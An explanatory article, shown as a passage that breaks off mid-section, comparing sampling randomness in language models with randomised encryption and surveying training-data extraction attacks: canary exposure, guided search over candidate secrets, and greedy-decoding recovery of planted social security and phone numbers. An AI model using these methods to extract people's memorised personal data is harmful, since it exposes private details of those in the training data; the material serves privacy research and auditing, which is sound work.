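# Does sampling randomness in language model outputs hide memorised secrets the way randomised encryption hides messages?

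## What is the question, and how does a language model produce text?

Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, a string that makes sense only to someone who holds the key. Some schemes are deterministic, meaning that the same message and key always produce the same ciphertext. Anyone who can run the encryption step can attack such a scheme by guessing. If the message is a four-digit code, the attacker encrypts all 10,000 possible codes and looks for the result that matches the ciphertext. The usual remedy is to mix fresh random bits into every encryption, so that each message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts and the comparison fails. Cryptographers judge these schemes by the IND-CPA game, in which an attacker names two messages, receives an encryption of one and must say which it is.

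Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one small piece at a time, often choosing each piece by a random draw, so the same question can produce different answers. They also sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including phone numbers and other personal details. The question is whether the random draws hide a memorised secret from someone trying to guess it, the way random bits hide an encrypted message. Answering it requires identifying exactly what is random when a model writes.

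### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model takes the text so far (the context) and computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, spell out the last step. The network condenses the whole context into a list of numbers, h. Each token i has its own learned list of numbers, w_i, and a learned offset, b_i. Its logit is the dot product of w_i and h, plus b_i, so a token scores high when its list lines up well with the context's. Logits can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. To get probabilities, the software applies the softmax function:

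p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator or user sets. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

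Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support assistant with a vocabulary of four tokens and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The same four logits give quite different probabilities as the temperature changes:

| Temperature | lookup_order | escalate_case | ask_clarify | deny_request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

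A low temperature piles probability onto the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. The order of the tokens never changes.

### Choosing the next token

If the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the context and the hardware details are fixed, the model computes the same token probabilities every time. Randomness enters afterwards, if at all, in the decoding rule, the procedure that selects a token from those probabilities. Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress this distinction in their law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They describe the trained model as a fixed probability distribution over texts, and attribute the variety in its answers to how the decoding rule uses that distribution.

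The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the toy example, that token is lookup_order at any temperature. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so each prompt has one fixed answer.

Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. We can picture the probabilities as segments of the line from 0 to 1, each as long as its token's probability. At T = 1, the segment for lookup_order runs from 0 to 0.637, the segment for escalate_case from 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains it. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random, so anyone who controls its starting value (the seed) can replay the same draws.

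As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, so sampling becomes greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that accepts a temperature of zero treats it as a special case and decodes greedily, or nearly so.

Two common variants remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, the toy assistant would choose lookup_order with probability 0.759 and escalate_case with probability 0.241, and never the other two. With k = 1, top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens sum to only 0.839, so the set also includes ask_clarify and excludes only deny_request.

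Whichever rule is used to choose a token, the software appends that token to the context and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on to the end. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token continuations, and a model that gave them all equal probability would essentially never produce a particular one.

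### Temperature zero in practice

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but the output of real services can vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its 2025 documentation that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. The researchers sent one prompt asking about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen family and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

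The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size in turn affects the order of the additions. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

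Other changes to the computing setup have similar effects. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, swapped only the attention backend, the software routine for one of the model's main computations, the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of processors and the batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less coarsely than the usual 16-bit formats, brought the variation close to zero.

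This variation is not a weak form of sampling, though. Rounding changes the last digits of a score, so, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, it can change the winner only where the top two scores are close. Lemley and Cooper report that greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, produced effectively all of the first *Harry Potter* book, and that the same prompt gave the same text on all the different hardware they used. If anything, this accidental variation should be least common in memorised text.

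### Memorisation and extraction

Lemley and Cooper say a model has memorised a passage when it gives unusually high probability to that specific sequence from its training data. The natural comparison is with the same model trained without the passage, so a memorised secret is a specific string from the training data to which the model gives far more probability than it would if the string had been absent.

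The comparison matters because some text is easy to predict. Any decent model can continue a run of consecutive numbers, even one that was not in its training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* by giving the same test passages to two models of similar size, only one of which had been trained on the passages' source. The model trained on the source completed about 40 percent of the passages correctly, while the other completed about 6 percent, largely number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

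Memorisation is a property of the weights, but nobody can yet find where in them a phone number is stored, so researchers mostly detect memorisation by extraction. They prompt the model with the text that came before a passage in the training data and check whether it produces the passage. Carlini and colleagues define a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the prompt "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly.

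A successful extraction is good evidence of memorisation, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of its absence, since a longer prompt often brings out a passage that a shorter one does not. However, the test gives the attacker an advantage, because the researchers have the training data and can supply the exact preceding text, which an outsider might have to guess.

The definition also relies on greedy decoding, where one attempt shows whether a prompt produces the secret. Under sampling, the same prompt can produce the secret on one attempt and something else on the next. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Its basic quantity is the extraction probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is exactly the memorised text.

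### What the attacker can see

How much an attacker can do with a memorised secret depends on what the model's operator exposes.

Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. An attacker with the weights can run the model privately, choose any decoding rule and read the exact probability of every token at every position. The attacker can then calculate the probability of any string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce the string.

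Some services keep the weights private but return token probabilities alongside the text, usually as logarithms ("logprobs") and often only for the few most likely tokens. This kind of access has become patchy. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, supported settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users got logprobs from GPT-5.1, while requests to some other GPT-5 models failed with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

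Many people have text-only access, meaning they send a prompt and get words back. A service may still let them set the temperature, and so choose between greedy decoding and sampling, but some models no longer allow this. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that the user supplies. Commercial services can also put filters between the model and the user, so a passage that the weights encode may never reach the user.

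### A door code

For example, suppose that a model's training data included the sentence "The code for the side door is 7391", that each digit is one token, and that an attacker types everything up to the number. At each of the four positions, whatever digits came before, the model gives the right digit probability 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 evenly among the nine wrong digits, about 0.056 each. A second model, trained without the code, gives every digit probability 0.1.

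At T = 1, the right digit's logit is about 2.2 higher than the others, since exp(2.2) is roughly 9 and 0.5 is nine times 0.056. That gap is far too wide for rounding to close. Greedy decoding on the first model outputs 7391 every time, while sampling at T = 1 outputs it with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or one time in sixteen. For the second model, the sampling probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The first model is 625 times more likely to output the code when sampled, so the code counts as a memorised secret even though a single sampled answer will usually be wrong.

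All of this is simplified. A real tokeniser might store 7391 as one token or cut it into two. A real model without the code would also not spread its probability evenly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) documents language models' habits in choosing numbers, which get stronger when a raw model is trained to be an assistant. The least realistic assumption is probably that the chance of getting each digit right stays the same "whatever digits came before". In one example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding matched the training text for 36 tokens, then missed the next one, which the model had ranked second. The rest of the output kept drifting from the original. A real model that got the first digit of the door code wrong might likewise go on to get the other three wrong, whereas the toy model still gives each of them an even chance.

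## What does semantic security promise, and why does it need randomness?

Suppose someone wants to send the door code 7391 to a colleague over a line that others can tap. Public-key encryption makes this possible even if the two have never agreed on a secret. The colleague runs a program that generates two matching keys, then publishes the public key and keeps the secret key. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext, but turning it back requires the secret key. In the best-known scheme, RSA, the public key consists of two numbers, n and s, where n is the product of two large primes. In the plain textbook version, the sender writes the message as a number m, raises it to the power s and keeps the remainder after division by n, written m^s mod n. The recipient knows the two primes and can use them to undo the calculation.

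### What an eavesdropper may learn

As far as anyone knew in 1982, RSA was hard to reverse without the primes, but Goldwasser and Micali (1982), two students at Berkeley, thought this was too weak a standard. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, they compared such schemes to a handkerchief over the face, which hides people from strangers but not from their mothers, and leaves their height and hair colour visible. In the same way, a function may be hard to reverse for a random number but easy for an English sentence, and it may hide a message as a whole while leaking parts of it. They wanted to let people play poker over the telephone, where leaking the colour of one card can spoil the game.

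Goldwasser and Micali's answer was semantic security. The fuller version of their work, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), requires that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext should be just as easy to compute without the ciphertext. They make this precise by comparing two guessing games.

An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing the public key and the ciphertext does not help an attacker with limited computing power guess any fact about a randomly drawn message noticeably better. The fact could be the whole message, one digit of it, or whether it is even, and the attacker may choose it after seeing the key. An attacker who knows only how likely each message is does best by guessing the most likely answer. For the last digit of a random door code, that guess is right one time in ten, and under a semantically secure scheme, an attacker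 who also has the key and the ciphertext does not do noticeably better.

Modern versions add some qualifications. In Reyzin's lecture notes, *Encryption*, the attacker is given the length of the message in both games, because encryption cannot hide length. The attacker may also have side information, such as a rumour that the code starts with 7. Reyzin also points out that the ciphertext and the public key together fully determine the message. An attacker with unlimited time could always work it out, so semantic security guarantees only that nobody can do so in a feasible amount of time.

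The exact meanings of "feasible" and "noticeably" depend on the length of the key, k. An attack is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k² or k³. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction as k grows. So 2^-k is negligible, but 1/k⁵ is not. Doubling k from 100 to 200 divides 1/k⁵ by 32 and 2^-k by 2^100. Repeating a feasible attack a feasible number of times cannot turn a negligible chance of success into a substantial one.

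### The IND-CPA game

Semantic security is awkward to check directly, since it covers every fact and every way of drawing messages. Cryptographers usually work with the IND-CPA game instead. The name stands for "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack", and the blog post *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* sets it out in four steps:

1. A referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
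2. The attacker picks two different messages of equal length.
3. The referee secretly picks one of the two at random, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker says which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so we measure an attacker's success by its advantage, the amount by which its chance of winning exceeds one half. The advantage runs from 0 to 1/2. A scheme is semantically secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage. Some books, including Boneh and Shoup's *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2023), double the scale so that the maximum is 1.

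The game is a demanding test, because the attacker already knows everything about the message except which of two it is. Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1984 that any scheme that passes is semantically secure. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, showed that passing the game, semantic security and a third definition by Andrew Yao are all equivalent once some minor technical choices are fixed.

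Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, later gave a short proof, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a program reads the last digit of an encrypted door code correctly 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a blind guess. To use it in the IND-CPA game, the attacker draws two random codes, submits both and runs the program on the ciphertext. If the program's answer matches the last digit of only one code, the attacker names that code, and otherwise flips a coin. The answer matches the encrypted code 30 percent of the time. It matches the other code 10 percent of the time, because that code had no influence on the ciphertext. The attacker wins with probability 1/2 + (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.60. The attacker's advantage over guessing is half the program's, and the same holds for any leaked fact that the attacker can check against a given message.

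The other direction is easier. If a sender only ever sends two messages, equally often, and someone can tell their encryptions apart, then the ciphertext leaks a fact about the message, namely which of the two it is.

### Encrypt and compare

If encryption is deterministic, the attacker can win the game every time by encrypting both messages with the public key and comparing the results with the referee's ciphertext. This gives the attacker the maximum advantage, 1/2, however long the key is.

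Sloan gives the case of a message that must be one of the eleven numbers from 0 to 10. We can try it on a toy version of RSA with n = 55 and s = 3. The attacker cubes each candidate and keeps the remainder after division by 55:

| Message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 0 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 9 | 15 | 51 | 13 | 17 | 14 | 10 |

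An attacker who intercepts 13 now knows the message was 7. Although 55 is easy to factor into 5 × 11, this attack never uses the factors, so it would still take only eleven encryptions if n had 600 digits.

Messages that are too unpredictable to list are safe from this attack, but a deterministic public-key scheme still leaks something about them. Sloan's example is whether the message's encryption ends in a 0 or a 1. Each message has only one encryption, so this is a fact about the message, and anyone can read it off the ciphertext. Semantic security covers every fact about a message, interesting or not, so no deterministic public-key scheme can have it.

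Sending the same message to several people can be worse. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali, in *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting*, describe an attack that works when someone sends the same m to three people who have plain RSA keys with s = 3. Using standard number theory, the attacker combines the three ciphertexts to find the remainder when m³ is divided by the product of the three n's. Since m³ is smaller than that product, the remainder is m³ itself, and the attacker takes an ordinary cube root to get m. This works even if m is unpredictable.

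### Hiding one bit

To defeat the comparison, Goldwasser and Micali built fresh randomness into a scheme that uses square numbers to encrypt one bit at a time.

Suppose n is 77, which is 7 × 11. Squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 after division by 77. Numbers that arise from squaring like this are called quadratic residues, and the rest are non-residues. Anyone who knows the primes 7 and 11 can easily tell them apart. Ignoring multiples of 7 and 11, squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 after division by 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 after division by 11. A number is a residue for 77 if both of its remainders are on these lists.

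A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol identifies numbers that pass one test and fail the other, even without the primes. It can't separate numbers that pass both from numbers that fail both, so the scheme uses only those two kinds. For 77 there are fifteen of each.

The recipient publishes n and a number y that fails both tests, say y = 6, and keeps the primes secret. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n, which is a random residue. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a random x and sends y·x² mod n, which is a random non-residue because multiplying by y turns a number that passes both tests into one that fails both. With x = 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. With x = 5, they become 25 and 73. To decrypt 61, the recipient divides it by 7 and gets a remainder of 5, which isn't 1, 2 or 4, so the bit is a 1.

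Suppose the attacker intercepts the ciphertext 61, correctly suspects that it encrypts a 1, and tries to check by encrypting a 1. The result is 73, which doesn't match. When n is 77, the attacker could list all fifteen encryptions of 1, but when n has 2,048 bits there are more than 10^600 of them. In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali remarked that an eavesdropper on their scheme might guess the message correctly and still be unable to prove it. They considered an attacker who understood the message without proof dangerous enough, so their security proof covers any guess that beats chance by more than a negligible amount.

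The proof turns a successful eavesdropper into a method for telling residues from non-residues. Suppose a program can tell them apart slightly better than chance, and we want to classify a number q. We multiply q by many random squares, which gives random numbers that are all residues if q is one and all non-residues if it isn't. Then we compare how often the program outputs "residue" on these numbers and on known squares. If the rates differ clearly, q is a non-residue. With enough samples, even a slight advantage over chance lets us classify q with near certainty. So if telling residues from non-residues is hard, doing it slightly better than chance must be hard too.

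Encrypting a message this way makes it much longer. A four-digit code fits in 14 bits, and each bit becomes a number as long as n, so with a 2,048-bit n the ciphertext is about 3.5 kilobytes.

### What the coins need

Cryptographers call the random choices in encryption "coins", after coin tosses. Adding coins does not by itself make a scheme semantically secure. Suppose a scheme encrypts the message deterministically and then attaches a random number to the end. It never produces the same ciphertext twice, but an attacker can cut off the random number and compare the rest as before. A subtler example is PKCS #1 version 1.5, an RSA standard that pads each message with at least eight random bytes before encrypting it. Reyzin writes that little can be proved about it, and a practical attack on it appeared in 1998, although the attacker needed more than the ciphertext.

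In the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, protection depends on four conditions, one of which is that the sender picks a new random x for each bit. If a sender uses x = 10 for two different bits, the ciphertexts are 23 and 61. Anyone can check that 6 × 23 leaves a remainder of 61 when divided by 77. Since 6 is the published y, they can tell that the first bit was a 0 and the second a 1.

The random values used in encryption must also stay secret. An attacker who learns x can compute x² and y·x² and see which matches the ciphertext, the same attack that breaks deterministic encryption. Predictable randomness is nearly as bad. Reyzin lists it among the main practical problems, because computers, phones and cash machines generally lacked good sources of random bits.

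Goldwasser and Micali could not prove that telling residues from non-residues is hard without the primes, so they assumed it. Mathematicians had long failed to solve the problem, which Gauss discussed in 1801. But anyone who can factor n can read every message, and a large enough quantum computer could factor it.

Finally, the recipient needs a key that works whatever random choice the sender made. The test with 7 and 11 gives the same answer whichever x the sender used, so the recipient always recovers the exact bit without needing to learn x. The randomness hides the bit only from the eavesdropper. This works because the recipient and the eavesdropper are different people, and only the recipient has the key. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork has pointed out that a database lacks this separation when its legitimate users may also be the attackers.

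### Many messages

An eavesdropper usually sees more than one ciphertext, so it matters whether its small advantage on each one adds up. It does, but slowly, and the usual proof is called a hybrid argument. *Public key encryption*, a chapter of Boneh and Shoup's book, gives a clean version.

An attacker submits a million pairs of messages. The referee encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair, and the attacker has to say which. We can imagine a series of cases leading from the first possibility to the second. In case 0, every ciphertext encrypts a left message. Each later case switches the next ciphertext to the right message of its pair, until in case 1,000,000 every ciphertext encrypts a right message.

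The attacker has some probability of answering "right" in each case, and the difference in this probability between the two extreme cases is at most the sum of the differences between neighbouring cases. Neighbouring cases differ in a single ciphertext, and the attacker can produce all the others using the public key, so telling two neighbours apart amounts to attacking one message. If no feasible attacker has an advantage above 2^-100 against one message, the advantage against a million messages is at most a million times that. A million is about 2^20, so the advantage is at most about 2^-80, or one in 10^24.

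Goldwasser and Micali had already used the same idea within a single message. We can turn one 14-bit code into another by changing one bit at a time, in at most fourteen steps. If an attacker can tell encryptions of the two codes apart, at least one step must account for a fourteenth or more of the difference in the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker can use that step to tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.

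The argument also extends to many recipients. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali proved that with n users who each encrypt up to q messages, the attacker's advantage grows by a factor of at most q × n. No general proof can give a better bound, because for some schemes the advantage does grow that much, but they showed that the popular El Gamal scheme avoids almost all of this increase.

The bound stays useful over many messages only if the advantage against one message is tiny. If that advantage were 0.01, the bound would reach 0.5 after fifty messages. No attacker can have an advantage above 0.5, so the bound would then guarantee nothing.

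### Doing without random bits

Some users want deterministic encryption anyway. A company that stores encrypted records on someone else's server may want to find a customer by name without decrypting the whole database. If each name always encrypts to the same ciphertext, the server can look it up as quickly as in an ordinary database. *Deterministic and Efficiently Searchable Encryption* (Bellare, Boldyreva and O'Neill, 2007) works out how much privacy such a scheme can offer.

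Their definition protects only messages that are too unpredictable to guess and that were chosen without looking at the public key. The second condition deals with the fact that the ciphertext is itself information about the message, because that information depends on the key. They measure unpredictability by min-entropy. A message has min-entropy of at least μ bits if none of its possible values has a probability above 2^-μ. A random four-digit code has a min-entropy of about 13.3 bits, and a random 128-bit string has 128 bits.

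One of their constructions takes an ordinary randomised scheme and replaces the coins with a hash (a scrambled digest) of the public key and the message, so the same message always gets the same coins. For a single message, if the hash is modelled as a perfectly random function, an attacker who computes q hashes gains at most about 2q/2^μ over an attack on the original scheme. For a random 128-bit string, an attacker who computes 2^60 hashes gains at most 2^-67. For the door code, 5,000 hashes bring the bound to 1, so it guarantees nothing, which is unavoidable for a message that anyone can find by trial.

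The hybrid argument also fails here, because a deterministic scheme can be secure for one message and insecure for several related ones. Bellare and colleagues therefore had to define security for groups of messages. They don't claim that real database fields are unpredictable enough, and they say that in some cases no privacy may be possible.

Symmetric encryption, in which the sender and the recipient share one secret key, doesn't always need fresh randomness for each message. The attacker has no public key with which to encrypt guesses, so a deterministic scheme can be secure for a single message. One example is the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length. If the sender reuses a key under a deterministic scheme, however, repeated messages produce repeated ciphertexts. The IND-CPA game for symmetric schemes accounts for this by letting the attacker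 request encryptions of chosen messages. Each encryption then needs a new input, but this can be a counter instead of random bits. The widely used CTR mode works this way and is safe as long as no counter value repeats under the same key. The counter doesn't have to be secret, because the attacker can't compute anything from it without the shared key. A counter would fail in public-key encryption, because an attacker could encrypt each guess with the likely counter values and compare the results with the ciphertext.

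## How does an attacker guess and check against a language model?

An eavesdropper can break deterministic public-key encryption because the public key lets anyone encrypt a guess and compare the result with the intercepted ciphertext. A language model assigns a probability to any string, so an attacker who can read those probabilities can test guesses without a ciphertext. In the door-code example, the model trained on the code gives 7391 a probability of 0.0625. It gives each code with one wrong digit about 0.007, and each code with four wrong digits about 0.00001. An attacker who scores all 10,000 codes will find that 7391 has the highest probability.

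The method comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, who used it both to measure memorisation and to extract secrets.

### Planting a secret and scoring guesses

Researchers can only check whether a test finds secrets if they know which secrets are in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore planted their own, which they called canaries. A canary is a sentence with a fixed format and a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the training data helps to predict a random number, so if the model gives this one a higher probability than others, it must be because the sentence was in the training data.

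They added this canary to the Penn Treebank, a 5-megabyte collection of financial news, and trained a small model that predicts one character at a time. They scored each guess by its log-perplexity, which measures in bits how surprising the model finds a string:

log-perplexity(x) = −Σ_i log2 p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

Each extra bit means the string is half as probable. In the door-code example, each correct digit has probability 0.5, which adds one bit, so 7391 scores 4 bits. The model that never saw the code gives it 13.3 bits.

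Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, so a low log-perplexity alone is weak evidence of memorisation. The researchers therefore scored all one billion nine-digit numbers to compare the canary with the rest. The canary had the lowest log-perplexity, 14.63 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differs from it in one digit and scored 18.56 bits, which makes it about fifteen times less probable. The next few numbers were also slight variations on the canary.

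### Rank and exposure

A canary's rank is its place in this list, with the most probable candidate first. Exposure puts the rank on a scale that takes the length of the list into account:

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank)

For a nine-digit number, log2(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9, so the scale runs as follows:

| Rank of the true number | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
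| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

The formula comes from counting guesses. Without the model, an attacker needs about half a billion guesses on average to find the right number. With the model, the attacker tries candidates in order of probability and needs as many guesses as the right number's rank. An exposure of 1 therefore saves no guesses, and each further bit halves the number needed. If a model has learned nothing about a canary, the canary ranks about halfway down the list on average, so *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives an exposure of about 1 as the sign of no memorisation.

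The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. For a four-digit code it is 13.3, reached when the true code ranks first. For a nine-digit number, an exposure of 13.3 puts the true number in about 100,000th place.

Scoring every candidate often takes too much computation, so researchers estimate exposure from a random sample. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares each canary with 256 others that were not in the training data. A sample of that size cannot show an exposure much above 8 bits, because a canary that outranks all 256 gets the same estimate as one that would outrank a billion. Carlini and colleagues avoided this limit by fitting a smooth curve to the scores and extrapolating. Their estimates can exceed the true maximum, which helps to show whether a canary ranked first narrowly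 or by a wide margin. When they tried to extract nine-digit canaries from many models, they always succeeded if the estimated exposure was above 33 and never if it was below 31.

Low exposure also indicates that a secret is fairly safe. The same team tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a canary they inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction.

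However, a canary's result may not apply to real secrets. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in the data used to fine-tune existing models, that is, to train them further on a specific task. One model, with about 20 billion weights, learned to classify bank customers' queries and repeat a reference code. When the code was visible in the input, the model only had to copy it, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the researchers blanked out the code in the input, the model had to produce it from the rest of the query, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. Exposure also depended on how often other canaries appeared. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared equally often, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared more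 often. A low exposure is therefore good evidence only about secrets that occur in the training data in much the same way as the canaries.

### Finding the best guess without listing them all

Listing every candidate is practical for a four-digit code and just about practical for a nine-digit number. For sixteen-digit credit card numbers, Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would take one graphics processor 4,100 years. They instead built up guesses one character at a time, using a method adapted from Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map.

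The search keeps a list of partial guesses, each with its log-perplexity so far, and starts with an empty guess. At each step it removes the most probable guess from the list, uses the model to get the probabilities of the next digit, and adds the ten possible extensions to the list. Adding a digit can never make a guess more probable, so when the most probable guess on the list is complete, no other guess can turn out to be more probable.

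We can try this on a variant of the door code. Suppose the model's most likely first digit is 0, with probability 0.3, while 7 has probability 0.2 and each of the other eight digits has 0.0625. After a 7, the model gives each remaining digit of 7391 probability 0.9. After anything else, it gives every digit probability 0.1.

1. The search asks about the first digit. The best partial guess is 0, at 1.74 bits, followed by 7, at 2.32.
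2. It extends 0. Every extension costs another 3.32 bits, so they all drop to 5.06.
3. It extends 7. The best extension is 73, at 2.47 bits.
4. It extends 73 to 739, at 2.63 bits.
5. It extends 739 to 7391, at 2.78 bits, which is now the best guess on the list.

The search finds the code after five requests to the model. Scoring every code would have meant working through 10,000 of them.

On a real model that had memorised a nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 requests instead of a billion. The search saves the most requests when the model has memorised the secret strongly. If every candidate were equally probable, it would have to go through all the partial guesses. The researchers extended many partial guesses at once, which made the search 50 to 500 times faster. The first complete guess was then not always the best, so they ran the search for twice as long and kept the best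 result.

A common alternative is beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best partial guesses at each length. It takes little compute, but it can discard a secret that starts with an improbable digit. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to measure how likely a model is to reproduce a passage with small changes. This takes about as much compute as sampling 20 answers. On Wikipedia text, the paper reports that 2.57 percent of passages were extractable from the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model, compared with 1.42 percent when counting only exact copies. Small changes matter more for a door code than for a novel, because one wrong digit makes the guess useless.

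### What one fixed answer can confirm

Some attackers see only the model's greedy output, without probabilities, and that output is the same every time. Carlini and colleagues showed that this can be enough to recover a secret. They trained a model on the Penn Treebank with one added sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120". When they typed "My social security number is 078-", greedy decoding filled in the rest of the number. In repeated experiments, typing the first two to four digits always produced the remaining ones.

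Attackers who don't know the first two digits can try all 100 possibilities and collect 100 completed numbers. If the result above holds, one of them is right, which leaves 100 candidates instead of a billion. Attackers who already have a complete number can check it by typing the first four digits and seeing whether the model outputs the other five. If the model had no information about a randomly assigned number, all five would match by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

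A match is therefore strong evidence, but a mismatch proves little, because greedy decoding reveals a secret only if every token of it after the prompt is the model's first choice. In the variant of the door code above, greedy decoding starts with 0 and never produces 7391, even though 7391 is by far the most probable code. Greedy decoding would also miss the canary 281265017, which ranked first among a billion candidates, because the model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. For this reason, Schwarzschild and colleagues measure exposure and greedy recovery separately.

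A test based on greedy decoding can also miss memorised prose. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, or about one in seven, when they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Greedy decoding gave a slightly different version, so a test that requires an exact match would have missed the memorisation. An attacker or auditor who already knows the text and can read the probabilities would detect it.

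Even so, greedy decoding alone recovers many secrets. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small open models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, including 2,000 emails with a phone number. They then typed the text before each number and let the model continue:

| Times the number appeared in the data | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
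|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The training went over the data three times, so the models saw even the numbers in the first row three times.

### Letting the model write the guesses

Searching for a number relies on knowing its format, but nobody can list all the ways a private email might continue. For an email, the attacker can instead have the model write several continuations and pick the most likely one. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this method on a public benchmark of passages that each appear only once in the training data of GPT-Neo, an older open model with 1.3 billion weights.

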